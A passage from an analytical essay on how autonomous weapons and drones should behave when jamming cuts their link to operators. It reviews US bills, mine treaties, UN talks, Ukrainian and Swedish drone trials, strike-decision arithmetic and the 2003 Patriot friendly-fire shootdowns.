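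| Coons-Reed bill | Human monitoring and a means to deactivate a weapon that misbehaves, with exceptions | Introduced in the Senate |
| House NDAA | An updated policy within a year, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | Approved by committee on 4 June |
| Senate NDAA, S. 4784 | A more detailed policy built on "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Approved by committee |

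The HALO Act revives the 2012 rule and extends it to autonomous weapons. This would close the larger of the old rule's two gaps. A drone approved to choose its own targets could do so only while its communications worked. If the link failed, it could still attack a target that an operator had already selected.

The bill bars a weapon that has lost contact from selecting, among other things, general classes and specific types of target that an operator has not previously selected. Read strictly, this means the operator must have chosen the individual tank or formation. But it could also mean that an operator may select "tanks of this model" before launch, and the weapon may then attack any it finds after losing contact. This looser reading would allow most of what the rule seems meant to prevent. The drafters could remove the ambiguity by stating that selecting a class of target does not count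 as selecting its members.

The HALO Act would also change the duty to stop or ask. A weapon that could not complete an attack within its limits would have to stop until an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem, whereas the 2023 directive lets the weapon obtain operator input without ending the attack first. The bill would be stricter only for a weapon with a working link, because a jammed weapon cannot reach its operator and has to stop under either rule.

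The Coons-Reed bill borrows the directive's language but changes its effect, perhaps by accident. The directive requires a weapon to keep its attacks within a set time and area, and to stop or ask an operator if it cannot. The bill joins these requirements with "or", so a reviewer would verify either that the design keeps attacks within those limits or that a weapon without such a design will stop or ask. As drafted, a weapon designed with limits might not need a fallback if it cannot meet them.

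The same bill calls for consistent monitoring of deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but operators cannot consistently monitor a long-range weapon under jamming. The bill would allow an exception for a weapon without continuous monitoring if the defence secretary reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, and any one committee could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This at least puts the decision before elected politicians, but a comparison made in peacetime may not hold if the weapon later meets new forms of jamming.

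The authorisation bill is the most likely route into law because Congress treats it as a bill it must pass every year. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the Senate committee's approval in July. Roll Call expected the full House to take up its version by the July recess (*Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate version is much more prescriptive, though it leaves unclear whether the directive's waiver would survive. Their comparison mentions no lost-communications rule in either version, but it is a summary and may omit one.

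In a later update, the watchdog group POGO (2026) said the NDAA was almost done, but the final text may still differ substantially from both committees' versions. None of the three separate bills appears to have become law.

### Manual control without a link

Kelly's bill calls for "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. This is the hardest proposal to apply to a drone, because an operator controls a drone over a radio link. Taken at face value, the bill calls for manual control even when jamming has cut that link.

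Two qualifications soften this. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only "when appropriate given system design". The clause also makes good sense in several situations:

- A ship's crew can take over a gun on their own deck even if every radio is jammed.
- If a spoofer misleads a drone's satellite navigation but leaves the video link alone, an operator can fly it by sight.
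- If the recognition model fails in fog, an operator with a working link can take back the choice of target.
- Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands through radio jamming.

For a drone that depends on radio, a mechanism "to enable" manual control could also be a manoeuvre that makes control possible again. A drone 5 kilometres inside a jammed area, flying straight for the edge at 20 metres a second, would get out in a little over four minutes. It would hold fire on the way and accept commands once it regained the link. This reading gives the word "fail-safe" a purpose, because the drone is less harmful while nobody controls it.

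The rules are therefore best read as requiring designers to provide a way back to human control, but only where this is possible. Current policy requires less. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean manual control, as Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains in a passage that Basumallik and colleagues quote. A person can judge the situation, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate by itself.

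A supporter of the clause can argue that its flexibility is an advantage, because Congress cannot write one technical rule for a ship's gun, a tank and a small drone. A general duty makes each programme consider a second link, a cable or a retreat at the design stage, when adding one is cheapest. It would also remain useful as technology changes.

The qualifications arguably leave little to enforce, because a manufacturer could call manual control impractical for a long-range munition, and the clause does not specify what the munition should do instead. The clause could also reduce military effectiveness, because an enemy could use jamming to force a fast automatic system back to slower manual operation.

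The sceptic is right about the missing instruction. The HALO Act works better for a jammed drone because its rule is a prohibition, which the weapon can follow without an operator. Kelly's bill works better for attended systems and for those in which only the AI or the navigation has failed. Congress could combine them by requiring a route back to manual control where possible and forbidding new target selection until an operator has regained control. The bill would also require tests under jamming, an incident repository and regular checks of operators' manual skills.

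### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

International law has dealt with weapons beyond their users' control for more than a century. Both sides laid naval mines during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some drifted into shipping lanes and sank civilian vessels after the fighting ended. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers torpedoes as well as mines that explode when a ship touches them.

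The convention has a different rule for each way of losing control:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

The rule for unanchored mines is close to a modern lost-link rule with a timeout. The countdown starts when control is lost, and the weapon must make itself safe without another command. A current of one knot carries a mine about 1.9 kilometres in the permitted hour, so the time limit also restricts the area at risk. The anchored mine resembles the train brake because the break that creates the danger also triggers the safe state.

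The torpedo rule is a precedent for drone rules, with an obvious parallel in a loitering munition that finds no target. But it does not govern such munitions, because the convention does not cover aircraft or their munitions. The convention also applies only in wars in which every belligerent is a party.

The standard for land mines is more exact. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and for most others that troops lay outside marked areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

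The two limits together determine how good the backup has to be:

0.10 × p = 0.001, so p = 0.01.

Here p is the backup's failure rate among mines that did not self-destruct. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the most allowed, the backup may fail in no more than 1% of the remaining mines. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could be left after 30 days, and up to 10 could still work after 120 days. If self-destruction failed in only 2% of mines, the backup could fail in up to 5% of the remaining mines.

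The multiplication is safe only if p is measured in mines whose self-destruction has already failed, because a single fault can disable both mechanisms. If a shared manufacturing fault did this in one mine in 500, 20 of the 10,000 would still work after 120 days, twice the limit.

The protocol describes self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component, such as a battery, that the mine needs to operate. In a mine designed this way, a battery that dies early may prevent self-destruction, but it also leaves the mine without the power to detonate. The explosive remains and still needs careful disposal. A drone with an electrically fired warhead could use the same principle, so that a lost drone could not fire the warhead once its battery was flat.

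Directive 3000.09 sets no standard as precise as the one-in-1,000 failure rate that an engineer can test a mine against. Its phrases "acceptable levels" and "sufficient confidence" leave officials to decide what failure rate to permit. The difference is partly reasonable, because a mine's fallback has a single task and a drone's has many. But a failure rate for one narrow function, such as the share of munitions that remain armed after their authorisation expires, would be just as measurable.

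Some drones may come close to the legal definition of a mine. The protocol covers munitions placed on or near the ground that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that lands beside a road, waits without a link and attacks the next vehicle arguably fits that definition. If it does, the protocol's duties on mines could apply to it, but the strict failure rates would not, because they cover only anti-personnel mines and the drone is designed to attack vehicles. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so a developer might try to avoid its senior review by calling such a drone a mine.

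### The UN negotiations

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same convention as the mine protocol. A group of government experts has been negotiating from a draft that its chair keeps revising. Recent versions mention self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation among the ways to limit how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates. These mechanisms suit a weapon that has lost contact because they work without a command.

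The draft gives them less force than the mine protocol does. It lists them as examples of how a state might keep a weapon within limits, and it sets no required failure rate and no deadline such as the one-hour limit of 1907. A state could use other means, for instance giving the weapon too little fuel to leave the approved area. That flexibility is sensible for weapons as different as a torpedo and an air-defence gun, but it leaves an inspector little to measure.

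On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text. Governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

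## Why keep autonomous functions running when the link is gone?

Current US policy does not require a weapon to abort an attack as soon as its link fails. Armies have a strong reason to keep it that way, because anyone with a cheap jammer can defeat a weapon that aborts when jammed. The same reasoning applies to a reconnaissance drone that flies home at the first burst of radio noise, but most of the argument is about weapons because the stakes are higher.

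### How a cautious fallback helps the jammer

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a strong operational case for autonomy that works without the operator's link, which it treats as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. An army that relies on drones this heavily could lose much of its striking power to radio noise if all of them need a link.

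These invented figures show how a fallback changes the enemy's incentives. Suppose a piloted drone with a working link hits its target on 60 of 100 flights. When jammed, one design aborts the attack, while another finishes it with onboard guidance and hits on 50 of 100 flights.

| Flights jammed near the target | Hits per 100 drones that give up | Hits per 100 drones that finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
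| Half | 30 | 55 |
| All | 0 | 50 |

If drones abort when they lose the link, each extra jammer saves more targets, and enough jammers make the drones useless. But jamming every flight saves only ten targets per hundred drones if onboard guidance can finish the attack, and a jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits. The enemy may therefore leave its jammers off, so onboard guidance can protect the link even on flights that never need the guidance.

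An enemy who can trigger a fallback also chooses when it begins. A ridge or a broken antenna cuts the link at a moment that suits nobody in particular, while a jammer can wait for the moment that does most damage. What the enemy gains depends on the fallback:

- If the drone holds fire or goes home, the enemy can jam for the few minutes that a convoy spends on an open road.
- If the drone finishes its attack on a target that an operator has marked, jamming no longer saves the target, but it does block an order to break off. An enemy could jam after the drone has locked on and then drive the vehicle in among civilians.
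- If the drone starts choosing its own targets, jamming removes the officer who might have recognised a decoy. The enemy can lay out decoys to waste the drones, or place them where an attack would kill civilians.

An enemy can exploit the last fallback more than any other, so a good argument for letting a jammed weapon finish its task does not justify giving it more freedom than it had before the jamming.

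CSIS goes further and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests, since CSIS also writes that no one has fielded full onboard autonomy, from finding a target to striking it, though Russia's V2U drone comes closest. CSIS makes the modest recommendation that the US experiment with autonomy in its own exercises, under conditions it controls. An army could do that and still keep a cautious fallback in combat until the results came in.

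### What terminal guidance has done in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones already finish their attacks when jammed, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator. The operator marks the target, and terminal guidance completes the attack. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026) relayed his account from Business Insider in August.

Zhluktenko's example is the Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy that connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. The drone can lose the signal when it manoeuvres sharply or dives steeply. If it aborted whenever that happened, it would abandon some attacks even without enemy interference. This detail is useful because it concerns ordinary flying rather than the drone's success in combat, about which a serving soldier has reasons to be optimistic.

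In an undated statement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The ministry gives neither the starting number nor the number of failures. If 100 hits from 200 flights became 1,000 hits from 2,000, the total would rise tenfold but the hit rate would stay the same. The figure is therefore good evidence that Ukrainian forces use the guidance far more, but weak evidence that it works better.

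The test in the ministry's statement is more informative. Drones from seven companies each had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit on at least two of three attempts, and six of the seven passed. If q is the chance of a hit on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is

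q² × (3 − 2q).

A drone with a true hit rate of 80% passes the test about 90% of the time, and one with a hit rate of 60% still passes about 65% of the time. If every company's drone had a true hit rate of only 60%, six or more would pass in about 23% of such tests. The result therefore shows that the guidance works, but the true hit rates could be well below what a buyer might hope for.

Having the pilot take their hands off the controls simulates a lost link fairly well, but it does not reproduce other battlefield conditions, and the ministry does not mention any smoke, decoys or similar vehicles nearby. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 20 metres a second has to guide itself for 25 seconds.

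Operation Spider Web, on 1 June 2025, brought this kind of guidance to wide attention. Ukraine used trucks to smuggle explosive drones close to Russian air bases. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) cites a CSIS assessment that AI tools were likely critical in training the drones' software, which could guide them to their targets if the operator's connection failed. 24 Kanal states more firmly that drones that lost the signal continued along a programmed route and struck their assigned targets automatically. Neither account gives the number of drones that did so. Parked aircraft are also nearly ideal targets for such software because they are stationary, have distinctive outlines and sit at known locations that planners can photograph in advance.

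Russia has pursued the same capability. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers announced in mid-May 2025 that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. The developers say it resists jamming and can strike on its own after an operator has determined the target.

In most of these systems a person still picks the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI handles functions such as tracking and the last mile of navigation, but typically not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to a *Small Wars Journal* article on a one-off Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants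 those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step.

Armies would want autonomous functions even if their links never failed, because these functions reduce the number of people needed per drone. By CSIS's count, a strike by one small piloted drone occupies three to six people. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics told the press that autonomous functions let one operator control more drones, which matters to an army that Russia outnumbers. But an operator who controls more drones has less time to examine each target before marking it, so the approval a drone relies on after jamming cuts its link is weaker.

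### When striking is better than holding fire

The choice between striking and holding fire can be written as a comparison of averages. Let p be the chance that the target is right, B the benefit of a correct strike, H the harm of a wrong one and D the value of holding fire. A strike is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, and holding fire is worth D. Striking is better only if

p > (H + D) ÷ (B + H).

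Suppose a correct strike does 1 unit of good (B = 1), a wrong one does 20 units of harm (H = 20), and waiting gains or loses nothing (D = 0). To justify firing, the weapon needs a probability of being right above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If holding fire would let an incoming missile through, D might be −10, and the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 21, or about 48%.

| Situation | B | H | D | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
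| Nothing lost by waiting | 1 | 20 | 0 | 95% |
| Few civilians or friendly troops nearby | 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| The munition can return for a later attack | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Holding fire lets a missile through | 1 | 20 | −10 | 48% |
| The same, and a wrong shot also lets the missile through | 1 | 30 | −10 | 65% |

The 48% threshold is right only if H, set at 20, includes everything lost after a wrong shot. If the defenders shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake, the missile they were trying to stop still arrives, so they suffer both losses. H is then 30 and the threshold rises to 65%, as the last row shows. The threshold is also 65% if the doubt is about whether there is a missile at all, because holding fire then causes a loss only when there is one. The defenders still have a case for firing on weaker evidence, but the case is not as strong as the 48% threshold suggests.

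Air-defence makers are building for this situation. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* describes a half-kilogram Swedish interceptor that works autonomously by default, with an optional data link. The company says the interceptor detected and engaged target drones in a live press demonstration reported in July 2026. An interceptor that sends no radio signals gives an enemy nothing to jam and no transmission to locate. H is also low if the interceptor attacks only small drones over an empty field, but the threshold would be much higher over an airport.

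With H = 20, the formula's threshold reaches zero at D = −20, which would mean firing at every object in the sky. Nobody can measure D, so a frightened planner, or a service that wants its weapon to keep firing, can justify almost any threshold by assuming that holding fire would have severe enough consequences. The commander responsible for the operation should set the values in writing before the jamming starts.

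### What the formula leaves out

A positive expected value does not make an unlawful attack lawful, so the legal question comes first. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Neither duty provides for trading B against H. Small Wars Journal asks who is responsible if a machine selects and kills a target that no human has confirmed, which cannot be determined from an average over many strikes.

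The weapon also has only a confidence score to estimate p, and that score may be far from the true chance of being right. The radar classifiers that Rainey and colleagues tested, for example, were right on up to 99% of simulated images but at most 87% of real ones. With B = 1 and H = 20, a weapon gains 0.79 per strike on average if it is right 99% of the time, but loses 1.73 if it is right 87% of the time. A developer who relied on the best simulated result would approve a weapon that did more harm than good in the field. A defender who jams the link may also be using smoke and decoys, so p may drop just when the operator loses contact.

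Finally, the formula treats each strike separately, although a fleet shares its software. If 1,000 munitions each have a 96% chance of being right, each passes the 95% threshold, but together they are expected to make 40 wrong strikes. Independent errors would be scattered across the front and the campaign, but errors caused by shared software can cluster. If the model mistakes tractors under tarpaulins for armoured vehicles, for example, most of the 40 wrong strikes might fall on one farming district in one week. A human pilot who makes that mistake can warn other pilots, but munitions that have lost their links cannot receive a warning.

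### Limits that a person sets beforehand

A middle course between aborting the mission and letting the weapon choose targets freely is to let it continue only within limits that a person set before the link failed. The old US rule on previously selected targets is one example. Four kinds of limit are common, and a weapon can check each of them without contact.

| Limit | What the weapon checks | How the check can fail |
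|---|---|---|
| A chosen target | Whether it is still tracking the marked object | Tracking jumps to a similar vehicle in smoke |
| An area | Its estimated position against a stored map | Spoofing or drift shifts the estimate |
| A time window | Its clock | The scene changes before the window closes |
| A class of object | The recognition model's label | A decoy or a tractor receives the same label |

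Limits contain mistakes and can also raise p, because a smaller area holds fewer objects that the model might confuse with the target. Suppose the model detects the target 90% of the time and mistakes 5% of tractors for it. In an area of 10 square kilometres that contains the target and five tractors, the model makes on average 0.9 correct detections and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 false ones. So 0.9 ÷ 1.15, or 78%, of its detections are right, which is far below the 95% threshold.

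If an officer with good intelligence narrows the area to 1 square kilometre, which holds half a tractor on average, false detections fall to 0.025 and 97% of detections are right. The model now passes the test, with the same faults, because a person did part of the identification beforehand. The gain depends on what that person knows. If the target has only an even chance of still being in the smaller area, correct detections fall to 0.45, the share of detections that are right drops to just under 95%, and the model fails again.

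A class limit works best when the class has a signature sensors can measure. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, as the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026) notes. A weapon is less likely to mistake a tractor for its target when it detects a military radar's pulses than when it has to recognize a shape under a tarpaulin, but the pulses give no information about who is standing beside the radar.

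### The Swedish trial

In January 2026, a small drone over a snow-covered range in Sweden detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. The trial was not widely known until TechRadar reported it in September. The AI came from the Swedish company Scaleout, which NATO's DIANA programme for new defence technology had selected as one of its 2025 innovators, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*.

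InternetUA, relaying TechRadar, names the drone as ALMA, a loitering munition concept that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors is developing with several start-ups, as Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* describes. Scaleout had published its own account of what appears to be the same trial, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), in February. It names a different airframe, the Airolit S1, but it explains the software step by step:

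1. A detection model running on the drone labels objects in the camera image, taking about 30 milliseconds per image.
2. The software estimates each object's distance from its apparent size, because it has the real size of each vehicle type on file. It then averages the estimates, giving confident detections more weight. Scaleout reports that the result came within 1–2 metres of the true position.
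3. A weighted formula ranks the objects, and the drone heads for the one with the highest score.
4. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.
5. When the model detects the target again with enough confidence, the drone steers at it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second.

The drone did all this within limits set by people. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that people drew the drone's map, set the parameters and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The earlier tractor example suggests that the map may have contributed as much to a correct strike as the recognition model did, because on a test range the people who drew it could make sure the area held no tractors.

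The trial did not test the software under jamming. Scaleout describes a mission with no network connection, while InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout. Both may be true if the link was there for the safety pilot and the software did not use it. Either way, the software completed the task without outside help in fog and at −18 °C, but the trial did not show what would happen if it went wrong and the pilot could not reach it. One strike on a prepared range also gives no useful estimate of p.

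The drone keeps ranking targets during the flight and can switch to a higher-scoring one without asking, which loosens the limits set by humans. The preset weights then help determine which target it attacks. Suppose the score is a vehicle's priority multiplied by the model's confidence. A command vehicle with priority 6 and confidence 90% scores 5.4, while a possible missile launcher with priority 12 and confidence 50% scores 6. The drone would switch to the launcher, even though that identification is as likely to be wrong as right. Requiring a separate minimum confidence above 50% for every attack would prevent this.

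The other weak step is finding a target again after losing it. Scaleout describes a confidence threshold for this but no test of whether the vehicle is the same one. At 20 metres a second, the drone needs more than four minutes to cover the trial's 5-kilometre range. In that time, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 2 kilometres, and another of the same type can take its place. The swap does not matter if the drone may attack any launcher inside a mapped area, but a drone restricted to the launcher an officer marked could meet the threshold on a different launcher and attack it without detecting the error.

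Andreas Hellander of Scaleout discussed the wider aim with Collins (2026) in *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection*. The article's headline summarizes the argument as "resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity". This is sound advice for any military edge AI system, including one that holds fire, because a no-strike default that runs on the weapon's own map and clock is also designed for disconnection.

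### When the scene changes after approval

Critics of the middle course object that the scene can change after a person approves an attack. Soldiers may climb out of the targeted vehicle with their hands up, or a family may walk past it. With a working link, the operator might notice and turn the drone away. If the link is jammed, the approval stands even though the facts it was based on have changed.

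Supporters can reply that this is true of most weapons. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, and nobody can call it back. The gunner's legal responsibility depends on what was known, and what precautions were taken, when the gun fired. A drone that locks on at 500 metres is out of contact for only 25 seconds, so the situation has less time to change. And if the army's alternative is a salvo of less accurate shells, a drone that aborts its attack when jammed may leave civilians in more danger.

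The reply is strong for a stationary target but weaker for a moving one, because a shell lands where the gunner aimed it, while a drone follows its target. In 25 seconds, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 200 metres, which is enough to leave an empty field and enter a village street. The drone would then attack the vehicle in a place that nobody approved. An area limit solves this problem. The operator marks both the vehicle and the field, and the drone breaks off if the vehicle leaves the field.

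An area limit does not help if the target stays still and people come to it. A bus that stops beside a parked tank changes neither the tank's position nor its appearance. The drone would have to look for people around the target, and a small camera does this badly until the drone is close. With an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a standing adult 500 metres away is about six pixels tall. At 100 metres the same person is nearly 30 pixels tall, which is large enough for a detection model to use, but the drone is then five seconds from impact. If it needs four seconds to steer to empty ground, it has one second left to decide.

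## What happens when people have to take the task back?

Some fallbacks hand the task back to a person. If the recognition model on the battery's drone fails in fog, the drone can still fly home by itself, but the officer at the command post has to find targets for the guns without the model. Senator Kelly's bill would require a way to return to manual control where practicable, but this is useful only if the person taking over can do the job. The officer needs a warning early enough to act on, an accurate picture of the situation, the skill to work by hand, and equipment that works without the AI.

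People also need the right equipment to take the task back, and this is easy to overlook. To find vehicles by eye, the officer needs the drone's video, but the battery may have given up the radios that carried it once the drone began sending marks instead. Without those radios, the officer cannot take over from the AI. The battery could instead post an observer on a hill with a rangefinder and a compass, but the observer has to be there before the model fails. A compass error of one degree shifts the measured position of a target 3 kilometres away by about 50 metres, which may be accurate enough for a first shot that the observer then corrects.

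### Planning four ways to communicate

A PACE plan for the drone's battery, with its primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods, might look like this.

| Layer | Method | What gets through | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Data radio | Marks, pictures and a shared map | Jamming |
| Alternate | Satellite terminal | Marks and still pictures | A dead generator |
| Contingency | Voice relay through a neighbouring battery | A few spoken marks a minute | The neighbour moves away |
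| Emergency | Messenger on a motorcycle | Written orders | Shelling, distance |

The communication methods should fail for different reasons. If the data radio and the satellite terminal share a generator, one shell can knock out both. Headquarters and the battery also have to switch methods at the same time. If headquarters switches after 5 minutes of silence and the battery after 15, they spend 10 minutes listening on different channels.

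The lower layers keep people in contact but carry far less information. Reading out a label, a position and a time, and hearing them read back, might take 20 seconds, so a voice relay can pass three marks a minute. If the drone produces ten a minute, somebody has to decide which ones to send. A battery can follow its plan, stay in contact and still lose most of its picture of the situation. An American air-defence crew in Kuwait faced roughly this problem in March 2003.

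### The Tornado

The crew operated a Patriot, a US Army missile system that can shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, one of its missiles hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), says that the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery that had proper voice and data links. They had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

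The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The software had matched the Tornado's descent to a stored flight profile. The profile was very broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought it should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The software also took into account that the Tornado had not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it, and the board suspected that the poor connection to headquarters was part of the reason. Loading the code might have made no difference, since a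 complete power failure would have prevented both kinds of reply.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

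The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The senior officer who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit should warn of every kind of IFF failure. A procedure for flying without IFF already existed, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know their IFF had failed.

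### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The software stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes, but it could not launch anything until someone returned a launcher to ready, a form of no-strike default. On 2 April, a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, later studied both shootdowns for the Army.

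Accounts of what happened differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided that it was under attack. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

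In Hawley's version, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

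The accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire and whether anyone deserved blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. In neither account did the extra people provide an independent check. In Central Command's account, they confirmed one another's error, and in Hawley's, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

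The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But there were also about 41,000 coalition flights, and the software's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

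Two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in the campaign, and two of those (18%) were friendly. A crew could reasonably trust the software to ignore a passing aircraft, but had much less reason to trust its recommendations to fire.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, improving the links between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. It found that a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion. Friendly fire has remained a danger since 2003, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another US Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, including the stress of a Houthi attack that came earlier than the crew expected.

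### What a no-strike default would have changed

A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did approve the shot. The rule would have had to require more, such as permission from a headquarters with a wider view or positive evidence that the track was hostile. The crew had only a radio relay, so their minute might well have run out before headquarters answered. They would then have held fire, and the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado.

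If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have let it destroy the radar and perhaps kill the crew. The troops they were protecting would then have had less defense against ballistic missiles. Switching off the radar would have removed the signal such a missile follows, but some missiles fly on to the transmitter's last known position, and the battery could not have tracked targets while its radar was off.

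The right default therefore depends on the type of threat. In the campaign, US crews fired at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado, and at ten supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real. Requiring confirmation before firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles, while allowing quick approval against ballistic ones, would probably have saved the Tornado with little added risk in that war. It would not have saved the F/A-18, which the crews took for a ballistic missile.

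Hawley's account of the F/A-18 suggests a different remedy, which is to separate getting ready from firing. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), the Army later added a Weapon Safe mode, in which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. The mode protects against a misunderstood order, but not against a crew that mistakenly believes a missile is coming.

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, went much further and barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, so it never became clear how much the rule weakened the defence against them.

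### How well people resume control

An Army general described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments can measure part of what happens in that minute.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, asked 204 people, mostly young university students, to keep simulated aircraft safely apart. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the decision to the participant. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by ordering one aircraft to climb. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning, and participants had to notice and resolve these themselves.

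Participants with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but did not resolve a significantly different share of them. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 3.2 kilometres in that time, a third of the required separation. Twelve seconds would have been a fifth of the time the Patriot crew had. Participants also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, as an operator's probably would be during an attack.

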